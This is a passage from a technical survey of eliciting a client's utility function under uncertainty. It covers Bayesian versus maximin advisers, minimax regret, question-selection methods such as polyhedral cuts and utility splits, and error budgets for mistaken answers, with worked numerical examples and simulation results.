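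Suppose the Bayesian gives A and B even odds and therefore takes the sure option, but only a tenth of the clients have utility B. The clients' average utility is then 0.019 lower than it would be with the gamble. If half of them have utility B, a maximin adviser who takes the gamble leaves their average utility 0.079 lower than the sure option would. In this example, ignoring a correct prior loses more utility than trusting a poor one. With larger stakes under utility A, the reverse could easily be true.

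With few answers, a Bayesian recommendation mostly reflects the prior. This helps when there are records of similar people, as in the prenatal study. Housing agencies are a harder case, because each has its own values and there may be no data on past choices. Vayanos and colleagues cite high-stakes settings like this as a reason to work with sets. With sets, the adviser also doesn't have to estimate and update a distribution.

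An adviser without data might try a uniform prior, which seems to favour no one. Olivier Toubia and co-authors point out in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2007) that the polyhedral method already assumes one implicitly. But a uniform prior over utility functions can be very opinionated. Divide the outcomes between 0 and 1 into N equal steps, and give equal weight to every non-decreasing utility function made of straight lines over those steps. The mean of u(0.5) is 0.5, and its standard deviation is

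1 / (2√(N + 1))

With two steps this is 0.29. With 100 steps it is 0.05, so the adviser is almost sure, before asking any questions, that the client finds a sure 0.5 about as good as a coin flip between 0 and 1. The finer grid adds a strong belief about the client, when it should only make the calculation more precise. The lowest possible value of u(0.5), by contrast, is 0 on either grid.

With many well-chosen answers, the difference between the approaches fades. The ambiguity set shrinks towards the true function. The posterior also concentrates there, as long as the prior gives some probability to functions close to the true one and the answer model is right. If the prior gives those functions no probability, the posterior can't concentrate near the true function, however many answers the client gives.

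Sauré and Vielma tested a milder error by moving the true average of the customers' weights away from the prior mean, about as far as a typical customer is from the average. The ellipsoidal method still predicted best, getting 86% of choices right after 16 questions, against 80% for both polyhedral methods. But all the methods started from the same misplaced prior, so the test doesn't show how a method without a prior would have done. One remedy is to estimate the population average from all the customers' answers together, using a hierarchical Bayesian model. After four questions per customer, this raised the ellipsoidal method's score from 76% to 79%. Using the same remedy with questions chosen by the probabilistic polyhedral method gave a score of 83%.

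A mistake about the class of functions harms both approaches. If every function in the class is exponential and the client's is not, the maximin adviser's guarantee no longer holds, and the Bayesian's posterior concentrates on whichever exponential function best fits the answers. The maximin adviser may get a warning, because the ambiguity set can become empty. If the Bayesian's model allows for mistaken answers, no set of answers can rule out every function, so the Bayesian has to check separately how well the model fits.

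### Probabilities need a common scale too

Averaging utilities across functions requires comparing their scales, just as taking a minimum does. Multiplying utility B by 0.4 reduces the sure option's advantage under B from 0.2 to 0.08, which has the same effect on the recommendation as multiplying the odds of B by 0.4.

The table shows how likely utility B must be before the adviser takes the sure option.

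| How the adviser measures value | Required probability of B |
|---|---|
| u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1 | 17.6% |
| u(0) = 0, u(0.8) = 1 | 20% |
| u(0) = 0, u(0.5) = 1 | 25% |
| Certainty equivalents | 37.5% |

In the last row, the adviser averages certainty equivalents, which don't depend on the scale of each utility function. The gamble is as good as a sure 0.56 under utility A and a sure 0.4 under utility B. But the average of the certainty equivalents is generally not the certainty equivalent under the mean utility, so the adviser can no longer use ū as a shortcut.

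A prior estimated from data doesn't solve this problem. Chajewska and colleagues give every woman's best outcome the value 1 and her worst the value 0. This scale treats the difference between the two as equally important for all women, including one who might find every outcome bearable.

### Between one prior and none

An adviser may have some idea how common utility B is without being able to name a single probability. The adviser can then keep a set 𝒫 of probability distributions over utility functions and guard against the worst of them:

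maximise over X: min { average of E[u(X)] under P : P in 𝒫 }

If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, this is the Bayesian rule. If 𝒫 contains every distribution over the ambiguity set, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst function, and the rule becomes maximin.

Suppose the adviser believes utility B has a probability between 10% and 30%. Both options do worst at 10%, where the sure option is worth 0.679 and the gamble 0.697, so the adviser takes the gamble. If the range is 20% to 40%, both do worst at 20%, where the sure option is worth 0.714 and the gamble 0.709, so the adviser takes the sure option.

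*Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies this rule to people whose preferences vary. Its example is Hannah, who is hesitating between two jackets. She values the first at 0.9 in one mood and 0.4 in another, and she always values the second at 0.5. The maximin rule picks the second jacket. But if her past shopping shows that she is in the first mood at least half the time, the first jacket is worth at least 0.65 to her on average. It would be the better choice as long as she was in that mood more than a fifth of the time.

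The average, 0.65, makes sense for Hannah, who will wear the jacket in both moods. It is less reassuring for a client with one fixed but unknown taste, who will get either 0.9 or 0.4.

The expected value depends only on the mean utility function, so Hu and colleagues show that their problem is an ordinary maximin problem over the set of possible means. This set can be much smaller than the set of possible utility functions. The more often Hannah states her preferences, the more precisely the adviser learns her average preference, even though her moods keep changing.

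They choose the size of the set by drawing repeated samples from the preferences she has already stated and measuring how much the mean varies. They then keep a central region of these means, whose size depends on a chosen confidence level. In a simulation with three attributes, recommendations improved as the confidence level rose to about 80%, then got worse as the set became too large. A theoretical formula for a set that is sure to be large enough was useless in their tests because it would have reduced the guaranteed value to 0. The method also needs a lot of data. The computed optimal value differed from the true one by more than 0.05 in 99.9% of simulations with 30 stated preferences, and in 39% with 200.

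### Turning down the caution

An adviser can also reduce caution without using probabilities. Liu and colleagues, like Wu and Xu, do this by considering only utility functions within some distance of a fitted one. In *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead take the function at the centre from the client's answers.

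They describe a utility function by its increments, the amounts by which it rises between neighbouring outcomes. Each answer gives a linear condition on the increments. The central function is the analytic centre, the point that maximises the product of the margins by which the conditions hold.

The client who accepted the sure loss of $500 makes a simple example. The increments are u(1,500) and 1 − u(1,500). Neither can be negative, and the answer requires u(1,500) to be at least 0.5. The analytic centre therefore maximises

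u(1,500) × (1 − u(1,500)) × (u(1,500) − 0.5)

which gives u(1,500) = 0.789. At this value, a 0.8 chance of $1,500 has an expected utility of 0.63, well above the 0.45 of a 0.45 chance of $2,000. The maximin rule picks the $2,000 lottery because it considers values all the way down to 0.5. Suppose the adviser considers only a fraction t of the distance from the centre to each end of the range. The lowest value of u(1,500) is then 0.789 − 0.289t, and the adviser picks the $1,500 lottery as long as t is below about 0.78.

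With many increments, the adviser has to decide which ranges to shorten. Zhang, Guo and colleagues offer two schemes. One limits how many increments may vary over their full range and fixes the others at the centre. The other uses a parameter γ between 0 and 1 to shorten the ranges by different proportions. With nine increments and γ = 0.5, the proportions run from 1 down to 0.33. At γ = 1, no range is shortened and the rule is ordinary maximin. Both schemes shorten the ranges least for the increments that hurt the chosen option most.

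The drawback is that the set may no longer contain the client's true utility function, even if every answer was correct, so the resulting figure is not a guarantee. Zhang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that shortening the ranges gradually reduces this risk without removing it. The analytic centre isn't neutral, because it depends on how the adviser writes down the conditions, including those that have no effect on the set. In the example, the answer already implies that u(1,500) isn't negative, but leaving that condition out would move the centre from 0.789 to 0.75.

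Their portfolio tests used monthly data from 2015 to 2019 and simulated investors who answered 50 questions. For two S-shaped utility functions, wealth stayed close to what the true utility function would have produced, whatever the value of γ. For a concave one, wealth under the full maximin rule was noticeably further from that benchmark than with γ = 0.1 or 0.5. This is weak evidence for somewhat less caution, because the tests cover only one stretch of market history and compare wealth rather than the investor's utility. Also, four of the ten "assets" were a volatility index and three Treasury yield indices, which nobody can buy directly.

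### Shortlist first, then use the prior

An adviser who wants to keep the full guarantee can still use a prior to choose among options that share it. Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026), in *Robust Procurement*, study this rule in a different setting. An expert designs a contract for buying a good from a supplier whose costs are unknown. The expert has a probability model, but an authority that doesn't trust the model must approve the contract. The expert therefore proceeds in two steps:

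1. Find all the contracts with the highest worst-case value. These form the shortlist.
2. Choose the contract on the shortlist with the highest expected value under the expert's model.

The two people could also be one person who has a model but doesn't fully trust it. Piotr Dworczak and Alessandro Pavan had taken a similar approach in 2022 to choosing what information to disclose.

In procurement, the prior still has a good deal of influence, because many contracts share the highest guarantee and the buyer can use the prior to choose among them. Mishra and colleagues find that if only the supplier's costs are uncertain, then under standard conditions the best contract is the usual Bayesian one with a minimum quantity added. This minimum affects only suppliers with high costs.

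Such ties are less common in preference elicitation. Between the sure option and the gamble, only the gamble has the highest worst-case value, so the rule never uses the prior. The rule is more useful with quasi-concave functions, where ties are common. For example, the score pairs (3,3) and (8,2) tie at −7 after the client's two answers, although (8,2) is necessarily preferred. A prior breaks the tie in favour of (8,2) if it gives some probability to functions that rank (8,2) strictly higher.

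Mishra and colleagues also consider a looser shortlist, which admits every option whose worst-case value is at least a given fraction of the highest. The sure option's worst-case value is 93.75% of the gamble's, so a threshold of 90% admits both, and the adviser takes the sure option if B's probability is above 3/17. The client gives up at most 0.043 in worst-case value for a better average.

Setting the tolerance as a fraction makes sense only if the scale has a meaningful zero. If the adviser gives (10,10) the value 0, all the other score pairs in the example have negative guarantees, and none of them reaches 90% of −7, which is −6.3. The adviser would have to set the tolerance in points instead. With a tolerance of 0.25, the pair (2,5), whose guarantee is −7.25, joins (3,3) and (8,2) on the shortlist. The adviser could then choose it under a prior that gives more weight to clients who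 care about the second score.

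## Which comparison should be asked next?

The adviser in the sure-option-or-gamble example knows only that the client finds a sure 0.3 at least as good as a coin flip between 0 and 1. This leaves u(0.5) anywhere between 0.643 and 1. If the client has time for one more question, an obvious choice is to split that range in the middle by asking whether a sure 0.5 is at least as good as a gamble that gives 1 with probability 82.1% and 0 otherwise.

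If the client says yes, u(0.5) is at least 0.821. The gamble is never worth more than 0.8, so the sure option is now necessarily preferred. If the client says no, u(0.5) is at most 0.821. The gamble's regret is at most 0.68u(0.5) − 0.48, so its largest regret falls from 0.2 to 0.079. The sure option's largest regret is still 0.1, so the gamble becomes the minimax regret choice.

This question guarantees the greatest narrowing of the range for u(0.5), but other questions are better for making this decision. The table shows what remains after the less helpful of the two answers.

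| The client compares a sure 0.5 with | Remaining range of u(0.5) | Remaining maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| An 82.1% chance of 1 | 0.179 | 0.079 |
| A 76.2% chance of 1 | 0.238 | 0.038 |
| The gamble itself | 0.294 | 0 |

An adviser who will make many decisions for the client, or who doesn't yet know what the options will be, should try to learn the whole utility function. An adviser with one decision to make should try to reduce the regret. With two options, that means asking the client which one they prefer. But 1,000 funds form 499,500 pairs, and few clients could compare two portfolios that each have 50 possible returns. In such cases, the adviser has to learn about the client's preferences from simpler questions.

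### Splitting the range of utilities

In Armbruster and Delage's random utility split, the adviser picks an outcome r at random and asks the client to choose between r for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Since u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, a gamble that pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has expected utility p for every client. The adviser sets p halfway between the lowest and highest possible values of u(r), so either answer halves that range. In a variant, the random relative utility split, the adviser instead draws the gamble's two outcomes at random and offers the amount halfway between them for certain.

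A random outcome may fall where the adviser already knows the utility quite well. Chen and colleagues therefore choose the outcome where the range of possible utilities is widest, a method they call the maximum utility split. Suppose a client is risk-averse, the slope limit is 10, and the adviser has asked nothing yet. The lowest possible utility function is the straight line u(y) = y. The highest rises to 1 at an outcome of 0.1 and then stays flat. The range is widest at 0.1, where utility could be anything from 0.1 to 1, so the adviser offers a sure 0.1 against a 55% chance of 1.

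If the client prefers the sure amount, the area between the lowest and highest functions shrinks from 0.45 to 0.225. A random split might have used 0.7 instead, where the range is only 0.7 to 1, and the same answer would have reduced the area only to 0.375. In the sure-option-or-gamble example, the range is widest at 0.5, so the maximum utility split gives the 82.1% question.

Finding the widest range is manageable because the limits have simple shapes. The lower limit consists of straight lines between the outcomes the adviser has already asked about. The upper limit has at most one kink between each pair of neighbouring outcomes. The widest range must occur at one of these outcomes or kinks, and a series of linear programs finds them all.

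### How fast does the maximum split learn?

Chen and colleagues prove that if the client never makes a mistake, every function in the ambiguity set converges to the true one. After m questions, the largest error at any outcome is less than

40 L log₂(m) / m

where L is the slope limit. They know of no such guarantee for the random splits or for the polyhedral method.

The proof relies on the sure outcomes all lying between 0 and 1, which means that for any small δ, among L/δ + 1 questions (rounding L/δ up), two must use outcomes within δ/L of each other. The first of these two questions halved the range at its outcome. By the slope limit, the range at the second outcome can be at most δ wider than that. The adviser chose the second outcome because its range was the widest, so by then every range was at most δ more than half the earlier maximum. Repeating this argument shows that the widest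 range shrinks towards zero.

The formula is not useful for a short questionnaire. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so an error bound above 1 gives no information, and for L = 10 the bound stays above 1 until about 4,900 questions have been asked. A more detailed version in the same theorem is tighter but still far from practical. It guarantees an error below 0.5 after about 400 questions and below 0.1 after about 4,400.

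The evidence for short questionnaires comes from simulations. Chen and colleagues simulated a risk-averse client with a smooth utility function, assumed a slope limit of 10, and compared the methods over 50 questions. The maximum split reduced the ambiguity set fastest. Its first question, about the outcome 0.1, ruled out the function that reaches 1 at that point. The random relative split needed more than 20 questions to rule it out. Under that function, all outcomes above 0.1 are equally good, so comparisons among them can never rule it out.

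The polyhedral method had the same difficulty when its initial list of outcomes was 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, but it did much better when the list was 0, 0.1 and 1. For 40 questions, the random split took four seconds of computing, the maximum split took about four minutes, and the two versions of the polyhedral method took between 18 minutes and almost two hours.

Chen and colleagues also built the methods into a simulated robo-adviser, an automated service that recommends investments. Every four weeks it asked the client one question and then divided the client's money among cash and five funds, covering energy, technology, gold, Treasury bonds and the dollar. The researchers used weekly returns from 2020 to 2023 and varied how often the client answered. The table shows the typical difference, in percentage points, between the portfolio's weekly return and the return on the portfolio that was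 best under the client's true utility function. (It is the square root of the mean squared difference.)

| Method | No answers | 11 answers | 22 answers | 44 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum split | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Random split | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Random relative split | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Polyhedral, starting with 0.25 and 0.75 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Polyhedral, starting with 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

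With 11 answers, the maximum split matched the returns more closely than any other method did with 44. But the test used one utility function, which satisfied all the method's assumptions, and a client who never made mistakes. It also measured how closely the returns matched, not how much the client would have lost by their own standards. The robo-adviser chose portfolios with a single function from the middle of the ambiguity set, so the results don't show how well the questions would work for an adviser who uses the maximin rule.

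### Cutting a polyhedron

To use the maximum split, an adviser must know the general shape of the utility function and a limit on its slope. It also works for S-shaped functions, but only if the adviser knows the reference point that separates losses from gains. An adviser who knows none of this can use a method that began in market research.

Toubia, Hauser and Simester's polyhedral method keeps every list of feature weights that fits a customer's answers, and these lists form a polyhedron. Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe how the method chooses the next question:

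1. Find the analytic centre of the polyhedron and the longest axis through it, which is roughly the direction in which the weights are most uncertain.
2. Follow the axis both ways to the boundary. The two end points represent two customers with very different tastes who both fit the answers.
3. Price each feature at its weight at the centre, give both imaginary customers the same budget, and work out which product each would buy.
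4. Ask the real customer to choose between those two products, and remove the weights that the answer rules out.

The program draws the budget at random and tries again if both imaginary customers would buy the same product. Since both products cost about the same, a customer at the centre would find them about equally good. The cut therefore passes close to the centre and removes a substantial part of the polyhedron whatever the answer. A good cut also crosses the longest axis at nearly a right angle, because otherwise the polyhedron becomes long and thin.

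Zhang, Guo and colleagues adapt this method to utility functions of one attribute. The increases in utility between neighbouring listed outcomes replace the feature weights, and a sure amount and a two-outcome gamble replace the products. The program tries ten budgets, rather than drawing one at random, and keeps the question whose cut is closest to perpendicular to the longest axis.

A fixed list of outcomes can make a correct answer misleading. In one example, the listed outcomes are −0.5, −0.486, 0 and 0.5, and the program treats utility as a straight line between neighbouring outcomes. The client prefers a sure −0.384 to a gamble that pays 0 with probability 0.6 and −0.5 otherwise. From this, the program infers that utility rises at least about as much between −0.5 and −0.486 as between −0.486 and 0. The client's true utility rises more than four times as much over the second interval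 as over the first. Because the true curve is far above the straight line at −0.384, the program wrongly excludes the client's true utility function.

The modified method avoids this by adding the outcomes in each new question to the list and rewriting all the earlier inequalities to match. If the client answers correctly, the straight-line function through the true utilities always stays in the set. Most of the new outcomes fall where the utility function is steep, where they do the most to improve a straight-line approximation.

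The table shows the results for a simulated client with an S-shaped utility function. The program was given neither the function's shape nor a limit on its slope. Both measures use a utility scale from 0 to 1.

| | 10 questions | 30 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest range at any listed outcome | 0.994 | 0.592 | 0.424 | 0.293 |
| Largest error of the central function | 0.191 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.054 |

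After ten questions, the central function is already a fair estimate, but the set still allows almost any utility at one outcome. This is a serious problem for a worst-case adviser, whose recommendation depends on the extreme functions. Zhang, Guo and colleagues therefore suggest alternating with a question about the listed outcome that has the widest range. This question is much like the maximum split, but its probability is the central function's value instead of the midpoint. Combining the two kinds of question narrowed the range further.

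They also found that rounding outcomes to one decimal place made the range shrink especially fast. Rounding leaves at most 11 possible outcomes, so there is much less to learn, but the result describes the utility function less precisely between them.

The polyhedral method is most useful when the adviser has little reliable information about the shape of the utility function. If the client is clearly risk-averse and a slope limit is available, Chen and colleagues' results favour the maximum split.

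### When the client distorts probabilities

All these methods take probabilities at face value. Under cumulative prospect theory, a client may prefer a sure 0.5 to an 82.1% chance of 1 because 0.5 is worth a lot to them, or because an 82.1% chance feels less likely than it is. If v is the value function, with v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1, and w is the function that distorts probabilities of gains, the client's yes means

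v(0.5) ≥ w(0.821)

With the distortion that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains in 1992, w(0.821) is about 0.63, so the answer would show only that v(0.5) is at least 0.63, not 0.82.

If the gamble's prize is some other amount y, the right side becomes w(0.821) × v(y), a product of two unknowns, so the answer no longer gives a linear inequality. Zhang, Delage and Xu design four types of question that do give linear inequalities. They extend the polyhedral method to learn the value function and the distortion together, separately for gains and for losses. Then they use what they have learned about the distortions to ask about the value function as a whole. They choose the questions by solving a series of mixed-integer linear programs. They test the method on synthetic answers and measure its hit rate, the share of choices it predicts correctly.

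### Questions that reduce regret

Boutilier and colleagues describe two simple ways to choose questions in their work on minimax regret. The first, *halve largest gap*, is to find the unknown utility with the widest range and ask whether it is above or below the midpoint. With n separate utilities, n questions are enough to halve the widest range, so the maximum regret eventually falls to zero. The second, *maximum utility split*, applies the same idea to a whole curve.

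This strategy can waste questions on outcomes that don't affect the decision. The *current solution* strategy takes the option that now has the smallest maximum regret and the rival that would make the client most regret choosing it, and asks only about utilities that affect the comparison between the two. The adviser has to find the minimax regret option again after every answer.

In the sure-option-or-gamble example, the comparison depends on u(0.5), which has a range of 0.357, and u(0.8), which has a range of 0.143. Under both strategies, the adviser asks about u(0.5) at its midpoint, which is the 82.1% question again. The 76.2% question guarantees a lower regret because it is chosen by considering what the adviser would recommend after each answer.

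An adviser can also ask the client to choose between two of the available options. Suppose the phone shop's customer gives the battery a weight q between 0 and 1 and the camera a weight of 1 − q. Phone X is worth 9 − 5q, phone Y is worth 5 and phone Z is worth 10q. If the shop asks nothing, it recommends Y, which has a maximum regret of 5.

| Question | Maximum regret after the less helpful answer |
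|---|---|
| X or Y? | 3 |
| Y or Z? | 1.5 |
| X or Z? | 0 |

The current solution strategy compares Y with Z, the rival that causes Y's largest regret. But the best question compares X with Z and leaves out Y, the phone the shop would recommend. If the customer prefers X to Z, q is at most 0.6 and X is the best of the three phones. If the customer prefers Z, q is at least 0.6 and Z is the best.

X and Z are also the two phones the shop should display if the customer could choose between two. Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier proved in 2009 that, in general, if the aim is to minimise the maximum regret after one answer, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask about.

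No question can do better than showing the customer the best set of phones and asking for their favourite. After the customer picks, the shop can recommend that phone, so the maximum regret is no larger than the regret the set already guaranteed. For any other question, suppose the shop instead displayed the phones it would recommend after each possible answer. Every customer would find one at least as good as the recommendation they would have received.

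### Planning for unhelpful answers

A question that looks useless by itself may be valuable in combination with others. Suppose a shop sells three phones to three types of customer, and each type values a different phone at 1 and the other two at 0. The maximum regret is 1. If the shop asks a customer to compare the first two phones, a customer who values only the third is indifferent and may give either answer. Two types therefore remain possible after the answer, and the maximum regret is still 1. But the shop can then ask a second question to distinguish those two types and learn which phone to recommend.

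Vayanos and colleagues plan several questions together. For the maximin rule, their problem has the form

maximise over questions: min over answers: max over X: min { φ(X) : φ fits the answers }

The adviser chooses questions, receives the least helpful answers consistent with some preference function, and then recommends the option with the highest worst-case value. Under the regret rule, the adviser minimises the maximum regret that remains after those answers.

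Choosing all the questions in advance makes sense if the interviewer won't have a computer, or if researchers want to compare several people's answers to the same questions. Otherwise, Vayanos and colleagues recommend choosing each question after seeing the previous answer.

Even the version with fixed questions is hard to solve. Twenty policies form 190 pairs, and there are about 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten pairs to ask about. Each set of ten yes-or-no questions has up to 1,024 patterns of answers, and the recommendation can be different for each one. Some patterns are inconsistent with every preference function, and the questions determine which ones. Vayanos and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

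They rewrite the fixed-question problem as a mixed-integer linear program. Its size grows exponentially with the number of questions, so they add variables and constraints only as needed. When the adviser can adapt the questions, they approximate the best plan. They choose the remaining questions as if these had to be fixed now, have the adviser ask one, and plan again after the answer. This approximation is cautious because each plan leaves out the adviser's later chances to adapt.

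In their experiments on synthetic data, these questions led to better recommendations than existing methods did when judged by the worst-case measures the method is designed to improve. These results support using the method when the adviser wants a guarantee, but they don't show that a typical client would be better off.

Vayanos and colleagues developed the method with the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority in mind. More than 66,000 people in Los Angeles were homeless on any given night, while only 22,769 housing units had become available over the previous year. A policy for allocating these units has to balance several aims, such as preventing people from becoming homeless again and giving the most help to those with the greatest need. Existing inequalities also matter, as Black people were returning to homelessness at almost twice the rate of White people. Officials agreed that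 the system at the time didn't reflect particular policy objectives.

Officials could choose between two policies but found it very hard to describe their preferences in full. Vayanos and colleagues used historical data to construct policies that differ in fairness, efficiency and ease of interpretation, then demonstrated how an agency could reveal its priorities by comparing these policies. Questions aimed at the decision suit this case well, since the agency needs to choose a policy and has little use for a complete description of its values.

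For some problems, though, a maximin adviser who plans for the least helpful answers has no reason to prefer one question to another. In the sure-option-or-gamble example, the gamble already guarantees 0.686. The client may have utility A, under which neither option is worth more than 0.686, and correct answers from that client never rule out utility A. No number of questions is therefore certain to raise the guarantee.

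The same thing happens whenever the maximin option is also the best one under a least favourable utility function. This is typical for a risk-averse investor who can divide money freely among assets. An adviser planning questions for such an investor should therefore try to reduce regret, or use a prior to judge which answers are likely. But questions can raise the guarantee when the options are separate, as with phones or policies. Asking the phone customer to choose between X and Z raises it from 5 to 6.

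### When to stop asking

If the client says yes to the 82.1% question, the adviser can stop because the sure option is necessarily preferred. If the client says no, the maximum regret is 0.079, and the adviser can still stop if it isn't worth taking more of the client's time when they could gain so little.

Waiting for the maximum regret to fall below a threshold can make the interview longer than necessary. In Wang and Boutilier's bidding test, the actual loss became small well before the guaranteed limit on it did. If the risk to unusual clients is acceptable, an adviser with a good prior can instead stop when the expected loss is small, as in the prenatal testing study.

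Waiting until the whole utility function is known takes even longer. If the range is at most ε at every outcome, the adviser can pick any function in the set, choose the best option under it, and lose at most 2ε. In the example, the widest range before the second question is 0.357, which gives a limit of 0.714, while the minimax regret choice already guarantees a loss of at most 0.1.

The adviser shouldn't stop merely because no single question is sure to help. In the shop with three types of customer, stopping then would end the interview just before the two questions that together settle the decision.

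The client's patience often limits the number of questions, and Vayanos and colleagues put a typical survey at about ten. When the interview ends, the adviser can apply the maximin or minimax regret rule to the remaining utility functions. Chen and colleagues instead average the two with the smallest and largest areas under the curve. Before the second question in the example, these are utilities A and B. Their average gives the sure option 0.821 and the gamble 0.743, so the adviser would choose the sure option.

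The adviser may also be able to spread the questions over time. Chen and colleagues' robo-adviser asks one question before each new recommendation and repeats it four weeks later if the client doesn't answer. A client who keeps using the service can therefore answer 44 questions without a long interview.

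## What if some answers are wrong?

When people face the same risky choice again, they choose the same option only about 75–85% of the time on average, as Chen and Liu (2026) note in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*. If each answer has the same, independent chance of being wrong, that chance is 8–15%, and the chance that all ten of a client's answers are correct is between 21% and 43%.

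One wrong answer can exclude the client's true utility function. In the sure-option-or-gamble example, suppose the true function is utility A. The client correctly says that a sure 0.3 is at least as good as the coin flip, but then mistakenly says that a sure 0.5 is at least as good as a 75% chance of 1. The second answer changes the maximin choice from the gamble to the sure option, with a guarantee of 0.75. The client actually gets only 0.643, which is worse than the gamble. The adviser cannot detect the mistake, because many functions fit both answers.

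The adviser would have noticed a different mistake. If the client had said that a 60% chance of 1 is at least as good as a sure 0.5, then u(0.5) could be at most 0.6. The first answer requires at least 0.643, so the ambiguity set would be empty. The adviser would know that something was wrong, but not which answer was mistaken. Both answers could even be correct, since a client who isn't risk-averse might sincerely give them.

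### Different mistakes need different remedies

People can slip on any question, however easy, for example by ticking the wrong box. Other mistakes happen mostly when two options are almost equally good. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) lists difficulty telling such options apart as one reason for irrational choices, along with random noise and conflicting utilities within one person.

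A client can also compare options correctly but have a mistaken view of them, for example after forgetting a fee. *Robust framework for the joint learning of consumer preferences and market segmentation* (2025) calls this "feature noise" and inconsistent choices "label noise". Its model guards against perturbations from feature noise and deals with label noise by giving past choices different weights.

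Sometimes the preference itself changes with the wording of the question, as it seemed to in the study of the polluted beach. The adviser can ask the question both ways and keep every utility function that fits either set of answers. An option's worst-case value is then the lower of its worst-case values under the two sets. If preferences change over time, the adviser can ask again, or use a model like that of Hu and colleagues, which treats the utility function as random.

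The hardest case is when the adviser assumes the wrong class of utility functions, because allowing for errors in the answers can hide the mistake. A client who chooses as in Allais's example gives answers that contradict each other under expected utility. With u(0) = 0 and u($5 million) = 1, the first choice requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be above 0.10, and the second requires it to be below. If the adviser allows an error of 0.001 in each answer, the contradiction disappears and u($1 million) must lie between 0.900 and 0.918. The adviser then seems to know the client's utility very precisely, even though no utility function describes the client.

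Repeating the questions helps to tell these cases apart. Random errors change each time, whereas a client whose preferences lie outside the class will keep giving the same contradictory answers. Preferences can also lie outside the class because they are incomplete. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which about half the subjects made choices that fit incomplete preferences but not the usual models of complete preferences.

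### A budget for errors

The simplest remedy is to let each answer be slightly wrong and limit the total. If the client said that W_k is at least as good as Y_k, the adviser requires only

E[u(W_k)] + e_k ≥ E[u(Y_k)], with e_k ≥ 0 and e₁ + … + e_K ≤ Γ

where K is the number of answers and Γ is the error budget. These conditions are linear, so the worst case is still a linear program and the adviser can still use its dual to find the best option.

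With only the first answer and a budget of 0.05, u(0.3) must be at least 0.45 instead of 0.5. The client may have accepted a sure 0.3 that is only as good as a 45% chance of 1.

| Treatment of the first answer | Sure 0.5 | 80% chance of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.643 | 0.686 |
| Error of up to 0.05 | 0.607 | 0.674 |
| Discarded | 0.500 | 0.640 |

The sure option loses more because its guarantee depends more on the client's answer about 0.3, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0.8. Once the error reaches 0.2, the answer adds nothing, since risk aversion alone implies that u(0.3) is at least 0.3.

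A small budget can also correct a bad recommendation. After the client's mistaken second answer, a total budget of 0.05 lowers the worst-case values to 0.700 for the sure option and 0.704 for the gamble, so the adviser takes the gamble, which is right for this client. The guarantee is still too high, because the client's actual error of 0.107 exceeded the budget.

Vayanos and colleagues use a budget of this kind for options described by several attributes. They assume that the value of an option is a weighted sum of its attributes plus a random shock. If the client reports indifference, the two weighted sums may differ by at most e_k in either direction. For normally distributed shocks with standard deviation σ, they suggest

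Γ = 2σ√K × erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function and p is the desired probability that the errors stay within the budget. For ten questions, σ = 0.05 and p = 0.95, this gives a budget of 0.37.

The formula assumes that positive and negative shocks cancel in the total error. But the allowances e_k can't be negative, so the total needed can grow in proportion to K, while the budget from the formula grows only with the square root of K. This makes little difference for ten questions, but the budget could be too small for several hundred.

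Vayanos and colleagues consider their model less conservative than a limit on the number of wrong answers, because it allows a wrong answer only when the client's preference was slight. This is true of a small budget, but a budget of 0.37 is more than enough to cancel the client's answer about 0.3, and under the worst-case function, the errors fall where they do the most damage. The adviser can prevent this by also capping each e_k, but then a slip on an easy question may exceed the cap.

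If the answers contradict each other, a linear program can find the smallest budget that reconciles them. For a client who says that a sure 0.3 is at least as good as the coin flip and that a 60% chance of 1 is at least as good as a sure 0.5, that budget is 0.043. The adviser should use a larger one, because the client's real errors may well have been larger. At exactly 0.043, every remaining function coincides with utility A from 0.3 upwards, so the adviser would seem to know the client's preferences in detail only because the answers conflicted.

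Similar sets can describe errors in other kinds of information. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2024) allows errors in the rankings used to weight experts, criteria and options, limited by a total budget or in one of two other ways. It applies the method to choosing an emergency supplier.

### Misperceived outcomes

If the client may have misjudged the outcomes by up to d, the adviser should change the outcomes in the constraint. The weakest conclusion consistent with the answer comes from assuming that the client saw the chosen option as better than it was and the rejected one as worse:

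E[u(W + d)] ≥ E[u(Y − d)]

(No outcome moves outside the range from 0 to 1.) This condition is also linear, but the adviser has to add the shifted outcomes to the program's list.

If the client may have mistaken the sure 0.3 for as much as 0.33 but understood the coin flip correctly, the answer shows only that u(0.33) is at least 0.5. The worst-case values are then 0.627 for the sure option and 0.681 for the gamble.

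Because the slope is limited to 2, a misperception of 0.03 can change utility by at most 0.06. An adviser could cover this with an error budget of 0.06, but that would lower the gamble's guarantee further, to 0.672. If misperception is the likely cause of error, it is better to model it directly.

### A limit on the number of wrong answers

A slip can be large, so the adviser may prefer to limit how many answers are wrong and not by how much. Bertsimas and O'Hair introduced this approach in 2013. It uses a variable δ_k for each answer, equal to 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. With utilities between 0 and 1, the constraints are

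E[u(W_k)] + δ_k ≥ E[u(Y_k)]

E[u(Y_k)] + (1 − δ_k) ≥ E[u(W_k)]

δ₁ + … + δ_K ≤ εK

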